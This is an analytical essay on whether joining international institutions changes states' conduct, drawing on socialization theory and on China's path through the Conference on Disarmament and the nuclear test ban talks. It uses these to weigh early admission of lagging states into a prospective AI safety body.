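# Whether joining international institutions changes states, and what this implies for admitting AI laggards early

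## The case for admitting states before they meet the standard

International institutions are the treaties, forums and standing organizations through which states set common rules and monitor one another's conduct. Political scientists have long disagreed about how membership affects a state. Some hold that states join bodies whose rules already suit them, or obey because breaking the rules would harm their interests. Others hold that officials who spend years in the same meetings come to act, and sometimes to think, more like their colleagues from other countries. The answer matters to anyone founding a new body, because founders must decide which states to admit and when.

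The founders of an international body for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) might want every member to test powerful AI models before release, report serious accidents and open its records to inspectors. Some governments already demand this of their companies and others do not. The founders would have to decide early whether to keep a government out until its laws match the standard, or admit it as it is and try to change it once it has joined.

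A club is a body that admits states only after they meet set conditions. Low-bar entry lets states join without meeting the body's standards first. The dispute is over laggards, meaning states whose rules and practice fall short of those standards, whatever their technical capability. A country with superb AI laboratories but no safety law is a laggard.

### Why members comply

Most members of an international institution will follow its rules, but that alone is weak evidence that membership changed them. Members may look compliant because compliant states are the ones that join or gain admission, which statisticians call a selection effect. A state can also follow every rule without changing its behavior if the agreement has little depth, meaning that it requires little beyond what members would have done anyway.

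Members may also comply under constraint, because inspections, penalties or rewards make compliance the better bargain. The result is often adaptation, in which governments change their behavior but keep the preferences they had when they joined. *Why Comply?* (Checkel 2001) describes this as the usual view among scholars who explain compliance by rational calculation. Constraint can begin before entry through conditionality, the offer of membership or some other benefit in return for a prior change of policy. An attractive institution can therefore change applicants as well as screen them, since some laggards will rewrite their laws to get in.

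The case for admitting states before they meet the standard depends heavily on socialization, a change in a state's conduct or aims that comes from social contact with other members rather than from material reward or punishment. The cause of the change matters even to founders who only want the laggard to improve. If rewards and penalties produce the improvement, the founders can apply many of them while the state is still outside. Membership may be the most valuable reward they have, and they can no longer offer it once they have admitted the laggard.

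Joining an institution can also lead a state to comply by changing its domestic politics. Duck of Minerva's *international institutions mobilize* (2013), a post on a political science blog, summarizes the argument with the example of trade. Before a country joins a trade body, the firms that fear imports have organized and the exporters who would gain from the rules have not. Joining gives the exporters a reason to organize, which shifts the political balance at home without any diplomat having to change their mind. This would be a good reason to admit a laggard early even if socialization turned out to be weak. If a state improves after entry, either process could be responsible. Checkel finds a similar pattern in research on human rights, where campaigners and trade unions use international norms to put pressure on their own governments, whose leaders can give way without believing in the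 norms.

### Three ways contact can change a state

Johnston (2001), in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, complained that scholars who see institutions as contracts tend to ignore socialization, partly because a change in what a government wants is hard to observe, while scholars who put socialization at the center of their theories had mostly not examined how it works. He examined two mechanisms, persuasion and social influence. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) added mimicking and applied all three to Chinese diplomats in security forums between 1980 and 2000. He concluded that contact there had made Chinese officials readier to accept limits on their own country's arms.

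The example of Mara, a hypothetical diplomat, shows how the three differ. Her country has just joined the AI body under low-bar entry. It has no law on testing AI models, and nobody in her ministry has worked on the subject.

At her first session, Mara does not know what a delegation is supposed to do. The other delegations submit a written report on AI accidents every six months, so she asks her ministry for one and sends another country's report as a template. The ministry has to find somebody to write it. Mara has no opinion on whether the reports are useful. This is mimicking, in which a newcomer copies other members' routines because it does not yet know how to act. Mimicking takes little effort, but it can leave the ministry with a desk, a budget line and an official responsible for AI accidents.

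Social influence is conforming to gain status or avoid disapproval, without a change of belief. Suppose a diplomat has spent a year at an institution that asks its members to accept inspections. The chair warmly thanks delegations that have opened their laboratories to inspectors, and hers is one of three that have not. Colleagues who used to sit with her at lunch have become cool. She cables home that the country is starting to look like an outcast, and the ministry agrees to one inspection, though it still considers inspections a waste of time. No one has offered money or threatened sanctions. Praise and blame work as rewards and penalties here, whether or not anything material follows from them.

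Persuasion is conforming because one has come to believe that the norm or argument is right. Mara also sits on a working group of eight people that meets privately every month. One member, an engineer whose judgment she has come to trust, describes a case where a test before release caught a fault that the developer's own staff had missed. Mara argues with him over several meetings and eventually agrees. She then presses for a testing law at home, and would keep doing so even if the body closed.

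Suppose instead that Mara's trade ministry had told her to vote for inspections because another member had made them a condition for selling advanced chips. Her vote would look the same from outside, but it would be adaptation, with none of the three mechanisms involved.

Scholars disagree about whether all three count as socialization. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, lists three different mechanisms: strategic calculation, role playing and "normative suasion", which is close to persuasion. He also distinguishes two outcomes, which Acharya (2011) describes in *Asian Regional Institutions and the Possibilities for Socializing the Behavior of States*. In Type I, a state has learned a role and acts as the group expects, whether or not it likes the role or agrees with it. In Type II, it has accepted the norm as right and adopted the group's interests,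 or even its identity. Both types require the state to ask what a member in its position ought to do, instead of weighing costs and benefits each time, and to keep up the new conduct when material incentives change. Mara's accident reports could become Type I if her ministry keeps filing them out of habit. Her testing law could be Type II. The inspection fits neither type, because the ministry agreed to it in exchange for approval.

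Johnston defines socialization more broadly. In a review of *Social States*, Foot notes that Johnston was dissatisfied with defining it as absorbing a group's norms, and wanted to count conduct that moves toward the group without any change of belief. The broader definition makes socialization easier to find, but it also includes changes that may not last.

Mara's inspection shows why. Her ministry put up with the inconvenience in return for approval. If the body moves its reviews into closed session, or the delegations she hoped to impress walk out, the ministry will still have the inconvenience but lose the approval. Her government might also find another audience that admires countries for refusing inspectors. Checkel argues in *Persuasion in International Institutions* that compliance based on self-interest is tenuous, because people recalculate when incentives shift, and that compliance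 based on belief is sturdier. He is writing about incentives of every kind, which include approval even though it isn't money.

One reply is that people who pretend to hold a value may come to hold it. The social theorist Jon Elster called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Someone who argues in public for selfish ends has to give public-spirited reasons, and may come to feel bound by them. Checkel is unconvinced, and wants an explanation of how pretending turns into belief and evidence that it ever does. Until someone supplies both, social influence alone gives us reason to expect good conduct while others are watching, but little reason to expect it otherwise.

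### When persuasion is likely

Persuasion matters most for a change that lasts, and it is also the hardest of the three to bring about. Checkel defines it as a social process that changes attitudes about cause and effect without open coercion, and he draws on social psychology for five conditions that should help:

- The listener is in a new and uncertain situation, perhaps after a crisis or a policy failure, and so has a motive to think about new information.
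- The listener has few settled beliefs that conflict with the message.
- The speaker has authority within a group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong.
- The speaker argues seriously and does not lecture or make demands.
- The conversation takes place in private, away from political pressure.

Novelty and an open mind would help a person learn even from a book. The other three conditions involve interaction with other people, and Checkel thinks they are what his account adds to theories in which people update their beliefs on new evidence. Acharya's survey of the literature adds the size of the group and the frequency and intensity of contact. By nearly all of these criteria, a delegate who flies in once a year to read a statement is unlikely to change their views.

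Checkel's best illustration comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization that drafts new rules through committees of government representatives and outside specialists. In the early 1990s it set up one committee on national minorities and another on nationality. Checkel interviewed members in five rounds over five years and read confidential summaries of their meetings. The war in Bosnia had made minorities a highly contentious subject. Positions hardened quickly, and the committee on minorities spent its five years trading concessions. Nationality was a duller topic. In a small working group of the nationality committee, people talked freely about what nationality should mean, and at least two of them appeared to rethink their views fundamentally.

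Two people is a small result for years of meetings. The committees also differed in subject as well as atmosphere, so comparing them cannot show how much privacy or small numbers contributed. Checkel describes his country studies as probes of whether the idea is plausible, calls the five conditions preliminary, and admits that he and others had tested complicated explanations against a few cases.

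The condition about settled beliefs has somewhat better support, because several research projects arrived at it separately. Checkel's example is Ukraine after 1991. Moscow had taken the major decisions in Soviet times, so the new state had few experienced officials of its own. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the presidential administration, had been an academic working on constitutional law and local government. He had to help decide who would count as a Ukrainian citizen, and he had few earlier views on the matter to defend. Checkel reports that Western officials changed minds in Kyiv in those years. But a state that is new to an institution can still send a veteran with firm opinions. Delegates arrive with existing careers, ministries and loyalties, and Checkel says that studies of the European Union (EU) cannot explain persuasion there without considering those ties.

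Scholars also disagree about which audiences change minds. Checkel expects persuasion to happen in small, private and knowledgeable groups, whereas Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, in their work on human rights, found that politicians who endorse a norm in public become trapped by their own words and eventually come to believe them. Checkel doubts that last step, but the disagreement matters for institutional design. A large open assembly suits social influence because it offers more people whose approval a government might want, but it is a bad place to admit that one was wrong. Johnston therefore treats socialization as a challenge to standard ideas about the best group size for cooperation. A body meant to produce both social influence and persuasion would probably need a public assembly and closed working groups.

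### The argument in four premises

The theory describes how contact could change a state. A recommendation to admit laggards early needs more than that. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Entry brings sustained contact between the laggard's officials and those of other members.
2. Contact changes the laggard's conduct beyond what incentives explain.
3. The change reaches the capital and lasts.
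4. The gain exceeds the cost to existing members.

Attendance records can do much to test whether entry brings contact. The premise has more support if the same officials return every year, sit on working groups and speak without a script than if the government rotates its delegates or sends no one. However, a state may get the contact without joining. Acharya observes that regional institutions in Asia influenced newcomers both before and after they became formal members. If observers and invited experts receive most of the benefit, the founders can invite laggards to the technical meetings without giving them a vote.

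Showing that contact has effects that incentives do not is much harder. The strongest evidence would be a change that required sacrifice, followed contact without any promised reward or threatened penalty, and did not occur in similar states outside the body. A change that came just after sanctions, or that outsiders made at the same time, would count against the premise, as would a record of concessions that required no sacrifice. Checkel asks whether people in these institutions are ever persuaded of something that powerful states do not want. If they never are, what looks like persuasion may be the effect of power.

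Researchers can also look for signs of belief. For *Why Comply?* Checkel interviewed eighty-five people, some of them twice, and asked them to rank coercion, bargaining, imitation and persuasion as descriptions of their dealings with others. He then compared their answers with media coverage and confidential documents. Someone who has changed their mind should give the same reasons in private as in public, while someone who is merely copying should have few reasons to give. These checks are sensible, but they depend on access to officials and papers, which a secretive government can refuse.

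Officials who act strategically may still have been persuaded. Johnston (2005), in *Conclusions and Extensions*, argues that a true believer may behave more strategically than a lukewarm one, because the believer cares more about winning. Mara, for example, might trade votes and flatter ministers to get her testing law through. The sign of persuasion is a change in officials' goals, whatever tactics they use.

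Deep change seems to be rare even in the EU, where officials from different countries meet constantly. *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation* (Checkel, 2004) reports little evidence of officials "going native" there. This should lower expectations for a looser body whose members meet less often. The finding is evidence against Type II change in particular, but it leaves open whether officials learn roles or conform to win approval.

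Even if Mara really has changed her mind, her country has not, at least not yet. Foot points out that *Social States* deals with the socialization of individuals and groups inside institutions, and how they then try to influence policy at home, rather than the socialization of whole states. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on how international and domestic institutions interact, Drezner distinguishes those who can propose a policy from those who can veto it. A convinced diplomat may be able to do neither. The institution may still help her, since, as Drezner notes, officials often use international organizations to get around opponents at home.

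Laws, budgets, permanent offices and changed practice in the relevant companies or armed forces would be evidence of change at home. Evidence that the change lasts must come later, after the original delegates have retired, a new leader has taken office or the foreign audience has lost interest. If the ministry overrules its own delegation, or the state abandons the new conduct once foreign approval stops, the premise that joining changes states fails for that case.

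Acharya complicates this test by proposing a middle category, Type III, in which a state acts from both calculation and norms. Its values have not permanently changed, yet it will not go back to its old ways. This may describe many governments accurately. But a state that still calculates could later reach a different conclusion, and only its conduct under changed conditions can show whether the shift was as irreversible as Acharya believed in 2011.

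This case assumes that the gains from admitting a laggard early outweigh the losses. To test that premise, the founders have to compare early admission with conditionality as well as with permanent exclusion, because a laggard might have improved as much, or sooner, if the club had made it change its laws before joining. A laggard with a vote can also weaken the next set of rules. It may influence the older members too, and Checkel warns that persuasion in small groups can end in groupthink, where a close circle talks itself into a mistake. Rules that stayed as demanding after the laggards joined, together with large and lasting changes in the laggards' own conduct, would support the premise. Weaker rules, slower decisions or lower standards among older members would count against it, even if every laggard had improved a little.

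## How China built an arms control bureaucracy after joining the Conference on Disarmament

In the late 1970s China had nuclear weapons but was a laggard by the standards of the arms control treaties. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis on two decades of talks between Washington and Beijing, describes China as skeptical of such agreements and somewhat hostile to them. Chinese officials denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as discriminatory, though it recognizes China as one of five nuclear powers and forbids every other member to acquire the bomb. In the early 1980s Chinese suppliers also exported nuclear equipment and materials, without international safeguards, to countries that wanted the bomb, and China directly assisted Pakistan's weapons program.

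### The terms of entry

China's leaders first tried multilateral disarmament talks in 1978, when they decided to attend a United Nations (UN) special session on disarmament. The session created the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of forty states that negotiates in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union had dominated the leadership of the previous forum, but the new one rotated the chair among all its members, which Medeiros gives as the reason China supported it. China took its seat in 1980.

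Medeiros mentions nothing that China had to change before joining, and China's later conduct suggests that the other members had asked for very little. It stayed out of the NPT until 1992 and kept testing nuclear weapons until July 1996. Any concession made in advance came from the two superpowers, which gave up their control of the chair.

The Conference on Disarmament also required little of China after it joined. Members discuss disarmament and negotiate treaties, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. China's entry is therefore weak evidence about organizations whose rules bind all members as soon as they join.

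Heavier commitments followed over the next seventeen years:

- 1984: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. China was also seeking nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, France and Britain, and to get them it had to adopt export controls that met minimum international standards. Medeiros dates the start of those changes to after it had joined the agency.
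- 1992: the NPT. China kept its arsenal as a recognized nuclear power and accepted a duty to work toward disarmament. The treaty contained no explicit standards for export controls.
- 1996: the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which China signed after completing a last series of tests. The treaty forbids all further tests and provides for inspections on site.
- 1997: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified that year. Members give up chemical weapons and must admit inspectors.
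- October 1997: the Zangger Committee, a group of states that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. China had issued its own nuclear export regulations the month before, at American urging.

Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, count only the test ban and the chemical weapons treaty as agreements in which China accepted verifiable limits on its own weapons. China had also joined treaties on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, but these did not constrain its arsenal. In the early 1980s, Beijing said it would consider joining talks on reducing that arsenal once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut theirs by half. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead, which let it decide when the cuts were large enough.

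The order of these steps fits the case for low-bar entry. China was in the conference for twelve years before it joined the NPT, and for sixteen before it signed a treaty that capped its own weapons. But the dates could be the same if China had simply signed each agreement once it had less to lose by doing so. To tell whether membership changed China, we need to look at what happened inside its government during those years.

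### Five officials and a pile of working papers

The conference discussed nuclear disarmament in general, the arms race between the superpowers, security assurances and a possible ban on chemical weapons. China needed a position on each, but its Foreign Ministry had hardly anyone who could write one. In 1982 the ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials, who had general knowledge of international organizations but were not arms control specialists. It also placed small teams in Geneva and New York.

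A year later China created the post of special ambassador for disarmament. Its ambassadors in the two cities had previously done the job alongside their other duties, and the new post gave its delegate the same standing as other countries' delegates. Qian Jiadong, the first to hold it, had been a secretary to Premier Zhou Enlai and had the confidence of senior leaders, but he had no experience of arms control. Like Checkel's Ukrainian official, the newcomers had few earlier views on the subject to defend, though they worked for a government that still doubted whether arms control was useful.

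Chinese diplomats began by copying other delegations, as Mara did, and Johnston uses this period as his main example of mimicking. Other delegations circulated working papers, so the Chinese learned to produce them. They also adopted the other delegates' technical style of argument in place of speeches meant for a wider public. Diplomats in Geneva collected foreign papers and sent them to Beijing, where a growing number of specialists reviewed them.

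The ministry had to borrow technical staff to work on technical papers. It turned first to an information center belonging to the commission that ran China's arms industry. The center mainly gathered material on foreign weapons. In 1983 it formed an arms control group of three to five people and began rotating staff through the conference, and by 1986 it had a formal program. The army's general staff began sending officers from its intelligence department in about 1982, at first to familiarize them with the subject. More than twenty had served in Geneva by the time Medeiros wrote. In 1986 an institute attached to that department published China's first openly available book on arms control. All four of its editors had spent time at the conference.

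Chinese officials also got to know one another through the conference. China's ministries had little contact with each other, and one retired diplomat told Medeiros that they had first met arms control staff from the army and the arms industry on their first trip to Geneva. Preparing joint positions made such meetings more common. By the 1990s the ministry was regularly bringing together thirty or forty experts to discuss how China should respond to new proposals.

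Some people joined this community because of influences other than the conference. China's first large arms control meeting, held at the resort of Beidaihe in 1986, brought together more than fifty specialists, and its main topic was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. Scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories took up arms control research only in the late 1980s, at about the time they began to meet foreign colleagues. The US National Academy of Sciences opened a dialogue with Chinese experts in 1988. Eight of them attended the first meeting and twenty-eight attended the third. Scientists at the academy that built China's surface-to-surface missiles said that American sanctions in 1991 had encouraged them to pay attention to international rules on missile exports.

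China could have these contacts without joining any institution. Stanford University alone hosted more than twenty Chinese specialists between the early 1980s and 2000, and several of the first went home to found research programs. This supports Acharya's observation that outsiders can receive some of the benefits of contact. But Medeiros ranks participation in the conference and other UN talks as by far the greatest influence on the community's growth, with American policy and exchanges in a supporting role. His judgment deserves some weight because the overall argument of his thesis is that American policy was the main force behind China's changes on nuclear and missile exports.

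### A say in Beijing and a stake in Geneva

In the early 1980s, no other part of the Chinese government had much arms control expertise, so the Foreign Ministry took charge of these questions by default. As the negotiations grew faster and more complicated, the ministry used its knowledge to take the lead in coordinating the other ministries.

The foreign ministry could still lose on major arms sales. From the mid-1980s sensitive sales required its clearance, yet in 1988 China sold Saudi Arabia about thirty-five medium-range ballistic missiles. Gill and Medeiros give two accounts of what happened. In one, the ministry opposed the deal. In the other, it accepted the sale but asked for changes, and senior leaders overruled it because they feared losing the money. Departments within the ministry also did not always know what others were doing. The American department had seen a draft of new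 international guidelines on missile exports but did not know that another part of the ministry was negotiating a sale that went against them. Around that time, officials at one large arms exporter told diplomats who objected that raising money for China's modernization came first and that the ministry should work out how to help.

The diplomats did better in the test ban talks of 1994 to 1996. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report published by Stanford's arms control center, calls these the first important negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty that China attended from beginning to end. The diplomats, the army and the weapons laboratories had to coordinate for more than two years, and the leadership finally sided with the diplomats.

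In the autumn of 1997 the ministry turned its disarmament division, which by then had fifteen diplomats, into a Department of Arms Control and Disarmament with about forty. The work had become too much for a division, the staff needed to specialize, and bargaining with other ministries and foreign governments required the authority of a director general. One division of the new department handled nuclear issues, one chemical and biological weapons, and one missiles and conventional arms. A fourth did research and followed security in Southeast Asia. The ministry was cutting staff elsewhere at the time, so the new posts were a real commitment. Sha Zukang, who led the department, had risen through the old division in the 1980s.

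Johnston argues that by then disarmament mattered to officials across the government, which created bureaucratic pressure for China to keep participating. Two other officials from the early division, Li Changhe and Hu Xiaodi, also became senior arms control diplomats. A government that wanted to leave the Conference would have had to overrule such officials. The department still exists. *Statements and Documents*, a list kept by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows its director general, Sun Xiaobo, leading the Chinese delegation to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026. He is also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs.

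Joining the Conference on Disarmament created a group within China that gained from participation, and as the group grew, the balance between ministries changed. This is closer to the argument about exporters in trade bodies than to persuasion.

### How good is the evidence?

Johnston chose China because he expected it to be a hard case. Its leaders had inherited a view of world politics as a contest of power, many observers thought it would become the main rival of the United States, and arms control directly affects a state's security. He looked for times when China accepted limits without side payments or threats. If contact could change China's conduct under those conditions, it should be able to do the same for less suspicious governments.

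China was a harder case for persuasion than for mimicking. A delegation without specialists has good reason to copy other delegations, whatever its leaders think about power, so the China of 1980 was close to an easy case for mimicking.

Johnston used quantitative indicators of participation to show that between 1980 and 2000 China went from its traditional skepticism toward arms control bodies to being about as active in them as the other major nuclear powers. To find out why, he conducted more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with practitioners from North America, Japan and Singapore. The interviews took place between 1996 and 2001 and were all anonymous, according to *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, Olson's (2012) review of *Social States*.

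Anyone who talked to Johnston about the early 1980s was therefore recalling events from about fifteen years earlier. The people easiest to find had probably made careers in arms control, which gave them reason to remember its growth as important. Readers also cannot check who said what. Johnston acknowledges that such a secretive subject is hard to research, and he may have had no better option, but these memories are weak evidence of what officials believed before they went to Geneva.

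They are a better guide to who hired whom. Medeiros describes much the same expansion, drawing on his own interviews, mostly from 2000 and 2001, and on public lists of China's delegations going back to 1980. His account is not fully independent of Johnston's, since he took some details about the aerospace scientists from Johnston's interviews, but the evidence that the bureaucracy grew does not depend on one scholar's sources.

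Reviewing *Social States* in 2010, Ambrosetti admired its account of how the specialists rose but thought it stopped too soon. The chapter ends once Johnston has shown that Chinese officials had adopted foreign routines and ways of arguing, which leaves open how the officials used them.

### Learning or adaptation

In the 1996 article *Learning versus Adaptation*, Johnston asked whether China had come to want different things or had only changed its tactics. China's growing staff of arms control experts is consistent with either answer.

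China's campaign against American missile defenses, which began in earnest in 1999, looks like adaptation because China was using new diplomatic skills to protect the deterrent it already had. Beijing feared that the defenses would cancel out its small nuclear force. In earlier decades its diplomats would mostly have complained in private, but now Sha gave interviews to American newspapers and appeared on CNN and the BBC. China sponsored UN resolutions with Russia and Belarus, and offered the Conference on Disarmament a draft treaty against an arms race in space. It also blocked further progress there, demanding that the United States first agree to negotiate such a treaty. Medeiros concludes that the Chinese had become "more sophisticated interlocutors and adversaries".

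Some of the new expertise had even less to do with restraint. In 1991 several aerospace exporters formed a research network that studied the international guidelines on missile sales and published a journal about foreign arms markets. Medeiros thinks the exporters clearly wanted to know what the rules still allowed them to sell. Anyone who measured China's commitment to arms control by counting its arms control researchers would have included these people.

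The arguments officials used in Beijing are harder to interpret. Gill and Medeiros find that the case for signing the test ban rested on China's national interests, including its image as a responsible great power, and see no sign that the leaders had become more internationalist. This is good evidence about the leaders but weaker evidence about the diplomats, because an official who had come to believe in a test ban would still have had to persuade people who did not, and appealing to the national interest was the obvious way to do it.

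There are a few signs that the scientists were persuaded. The American physicist Richard Garwin's arguments about the dangers of proliferation apparently played a key part in winning support for NPT membership at the institute that worked on China's warhead designs. In the National Academy talks, American participants raised ideas that their Chinese counterparts did not seem to have considered, such as taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Medeiros admits that most of the evidence for this influence rests on anecdotes and on events happening close together in time. The contact took place through publications and unofficial exchanges, so China's seat in Geneva may have had little to do with any change in the scientists' views.

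People can also use what they learn for an old purpose. American scientists who opposed missile defense explained to younger Chinese colleagues how certain systems could undermine the treaty that restricted such defenses. The Chinese scientists took up the argument and, in the mid-1990s, pressed the Foreign Ministry to give the subject a higher priority. They seem to have been sincerely convinced, and their new belief made China a more determined opponent of American policy.

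The dates also limit how much the bureaucracy can explain. China's leaders decided to attend disarmament talks in 1978, as the country was opening to the world and before the conference existed. The forty-person department was created after the test ban, so it cannot have caused China's decision to sign it, and it may itself be a result of the leadership's new interest in arms control. Any independent influence must have come between those dates, when a division that grew from five people to fifteen was writing China's positions.

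A staff that size could still have mattered. China's leaders had once heard about nuclear weapons mainly from the people who built and commanded them. Now they also heard from diplomats whose work depended on reaching agreements. Different advice about how to pursue the same aims can change a state's decisions. That change would be adaptation in Beijing, produced partly by an organization China had built to fill its seat at the conference.

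## Why China signed the nuclear test ban and accepted limits on landmines

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in January 1994. China had been a member for fourteen years, but no treaty it had joined genuinely limited its own nuclear weapons. The test ban would limit them, and it came at a bad time for China's weapons builders, who were in the middle of the country's first major program to modernize its missiles and warheads. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) describes China as a reluctant participant that had earlier tried to prevent such talks from starting.

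China signed the test ban treaty in September 1996. Johnston attributes this to social influence, meaning that China conformed to avoid disapproval and protect its standing without coming to believe in the ban. If he is right, the other members of a forum can sometimes change a laggard's position on national security without paying or threatening it. Several rival explanations don't involve social pressure, so it matters what China demanded in the talks and when it gave way.

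### China in the test ban talks

On October 5, 1993, before the talks opened, China promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996". Rebecca Johnson writes in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that Chinese diplomats often repeated the date to make clear that they also meant no earlier. Johnson, a researcher and former Greenpeace campaigner, reported on the talks from Geneva and interviewed several of the ambassadors, including China's. She wanted a test ban and is impatient with delay, but her account of who proposed what draws partly on notes she took at the time.

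At first, China wanted the treaty to forbid any weapon test that released nuclear energy, with exact definitions, because it feared that countries with better technology would exploit any loophole. The other four nuclear powers were bargaining in private over how big an explosion to permit. The United States wanted to allow the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of explosive, and France as much as 300 tons. China refused to name a figure, but it asked the conference to permit nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes under international supervision. Sha Zukang, its ambassador, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a technology it might one day need. Hardly anyone agreed. The device used in a peaceful explosion is essentially the same as a bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already abandoned their own programs.

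China kept testing nuclear weapons throughout the test ban talks, exploding six devices between June 1994 and July 1996. Gill and Medeiros calculate that this was more than twice its usual rate. Russia, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992. France resumed in September 1995 and finished in January 1996, after which China was the only country still testing while it negotiated the ban.

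In the spring of 1995, NPT members met in New York to decide whether to extend the treaty. China's military had planned a test for early May, which could have fallen during the meeting. Diplomats from the other nuclear powers learned of the preparations and urged China to wait, and Rebecca Johnson reports a claim that China waited only because of their efforts. On May 11 the conference extended the treaty and called on the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing, and China conducted its test four days later.

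China's demand for a right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions already faced wide opposition. At the New York meeting, Australia circulated a paper, signed by forty-one other states, noting that nobody had demonstrated any benefit from such explosions. In early 1996 Russia and Iran suggested ways to regulate them instead of banning them. Several delegations showed interest until campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could use the arrangement as a reason to keep designing devices. India further weakened China's case by proposing that any country that had already conducted a peaceful explosion should keep the right to conduct more, which would have included India.

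On June 6, 1996, Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada then helped China draft a face-saving clause. A conference reviewing the treaty may discuss allowing these explosions if a member asks, but any single country can block them, because both the conference's approval and the treaty amendment that must follow require consensus.

China did much better on inspections. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it. China wanted the council to vote first, with two-thirds in favor, or thirty-four of its fifty-one members. The chairman of the talks proposed a simple majority of twenty-six. Sha called the matter "make or break" and said that China would not sign. The United States had been telling other delegations that the text was closed, but in August it agreed to reopen it and settled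 with China on thirty votes. China was less successful in trying to stop countries from using their own intelligence to request inspections. The treaty allows such evidence if countries gathered it in keeping with international law, which the negotiators understood to rule out espionage.

In early June 1996, China announced that it would test once more and then stop. It conducted its forty-fifth and last test on July 29 and began a moratorium the next day. The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban treaty on September 10 by 158 votes to 3 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). When the treaty opened for signature two weeks later, China was the second country to sign (CAPSS, an Indian defense research center, 2026). It has not ratified the treaty (The Strategist, *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*).

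### What the ban cost China

Weapon designers use nuclear tests to learn whether a new warhead works and to gather data for checking old ones without exploding them. By 1996 the United States had tested 1,032 times, France 210 times and China 45 times, according to the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. The United States was also spending heavily on laboratory methods to replace testing, and France had used its final tests to prepare its own. A ban would tend to preserve these differences. Sun (1997), in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, compared how mature each country's program was and how well each had prepared to stop testing, and concluded that the ban would constrain China more than any other nuclear power.

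Chinese strategists feared American missile defenses, which made a halt to testing look even riskier. Officers and weapons scientists did not oppose the treaty in principle, but they argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. Opinion did not divide neatly between soldiers and civilians. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that the American demand to ban all nuclear explosions was unreasonable, while Zou Yunhua, a serving officer who joined the delegation in Geneva, had written in January 1994 that the treaty was "an inevitable development".

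Sun worked in the weapons complex, whose staff had reason to exaggerate what they were losing. There is also some evidence that the loss was smaller than it looked. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress alleged in the Cox Report that China had stolen information on several American warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced. China's government denied this and said its own scientists had mastered the design of small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. Gill and Medeiros point out that if either account is true, China's weapons program was more advanced than Western analysts had assumed, which would have made a test ban easier for its leaders to accept.

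But the laboratories were in an unusual hurry. More than 70 percent of China's tests took place in May, June, September or October. During the talks, it tested in July and August for the first time, and it tested twice a year for three years in a row, which it had never done before. The laboratories would have had little reason to rush, or to provoke so many complaints, if they already had everything they needed. China probably did give something up by accepting the ban, though nobody outside the program can say how much.

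### The evidence that disapproval mattered

Johnston argues that China's negotiators looked for compromises that would spare it harsh criticism and preserve its image as a responsible great power, especially after governments outside the West had condemned its tests. The army and the weapons laboratories would lose from those compromises, so his explanation holds only if China's leaders cared enough about its standing to overrule the people in charge of its weapons.

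Many of the complaints came from poor countries without nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, near China's test site, formally protested on environmental grounds, and demonstrators gathered at Chinese embassies in their capitals. Jiang Zemin, China's president, replied that he understood their concerns but that there was no evidence of harm. When China stopped testing, its government said it was responding in part to the appeal of "the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

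That statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that had finished testing anyway would want to present its decision as a response to others. The same text also describes at length the hardships and sacrifices of China's nuclear workers. Gill and Medeiros read this as an attempt to reassure the military and scientific community, which suggests the leaders knew they were asking that community to give something up.

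Officials' private arguments are more useful. According to interviews by Gill and Medeiros, the Foreign Ministry argued that China's stature was at stake and that obstructing the treaty would leave it less room for maneuver in its diplomacy. Sha himself made this case to military leaders who wanted more tests. Appealing to foreign opinion in front of them brought him no obvious diplomatic credit, so he probably thought the argument would work. The ministry also promised benefits, including calmer conditions for economic growth and further disarmament by the United States and Russia, and nobody has shown which of these arguments persuaded the leadership. The interviewees may also have wanted credit for winning the debate.

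China's decision to drop its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions is weaker evidence of social influence than it seems. China was almost alone on the issue and gave way without visibly getting anything in return, as social influence would predict. However, most delegations at first assumed the demand was a bargaining chip, and Gill and Medeiros think it also slowed the talks and gave China's weapons laboratories more time. China dropped it the same month it announced its final test, when it no longer needed the delay. Rebecca Johnson came to doubt that the demand was only a bargaining chip, because Beijing had staked so much prestige on it, but prestige would also explain why China held on for so long.

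China's testing record is plain evidence against the strong version of Johnston's claim. In late 1995 China voted against a General Assembly resolution urging an end to testing, and it then tested twice more. International disapproval may have delayed the May 1995 test by a week or two, but it did not stop the series of tests.

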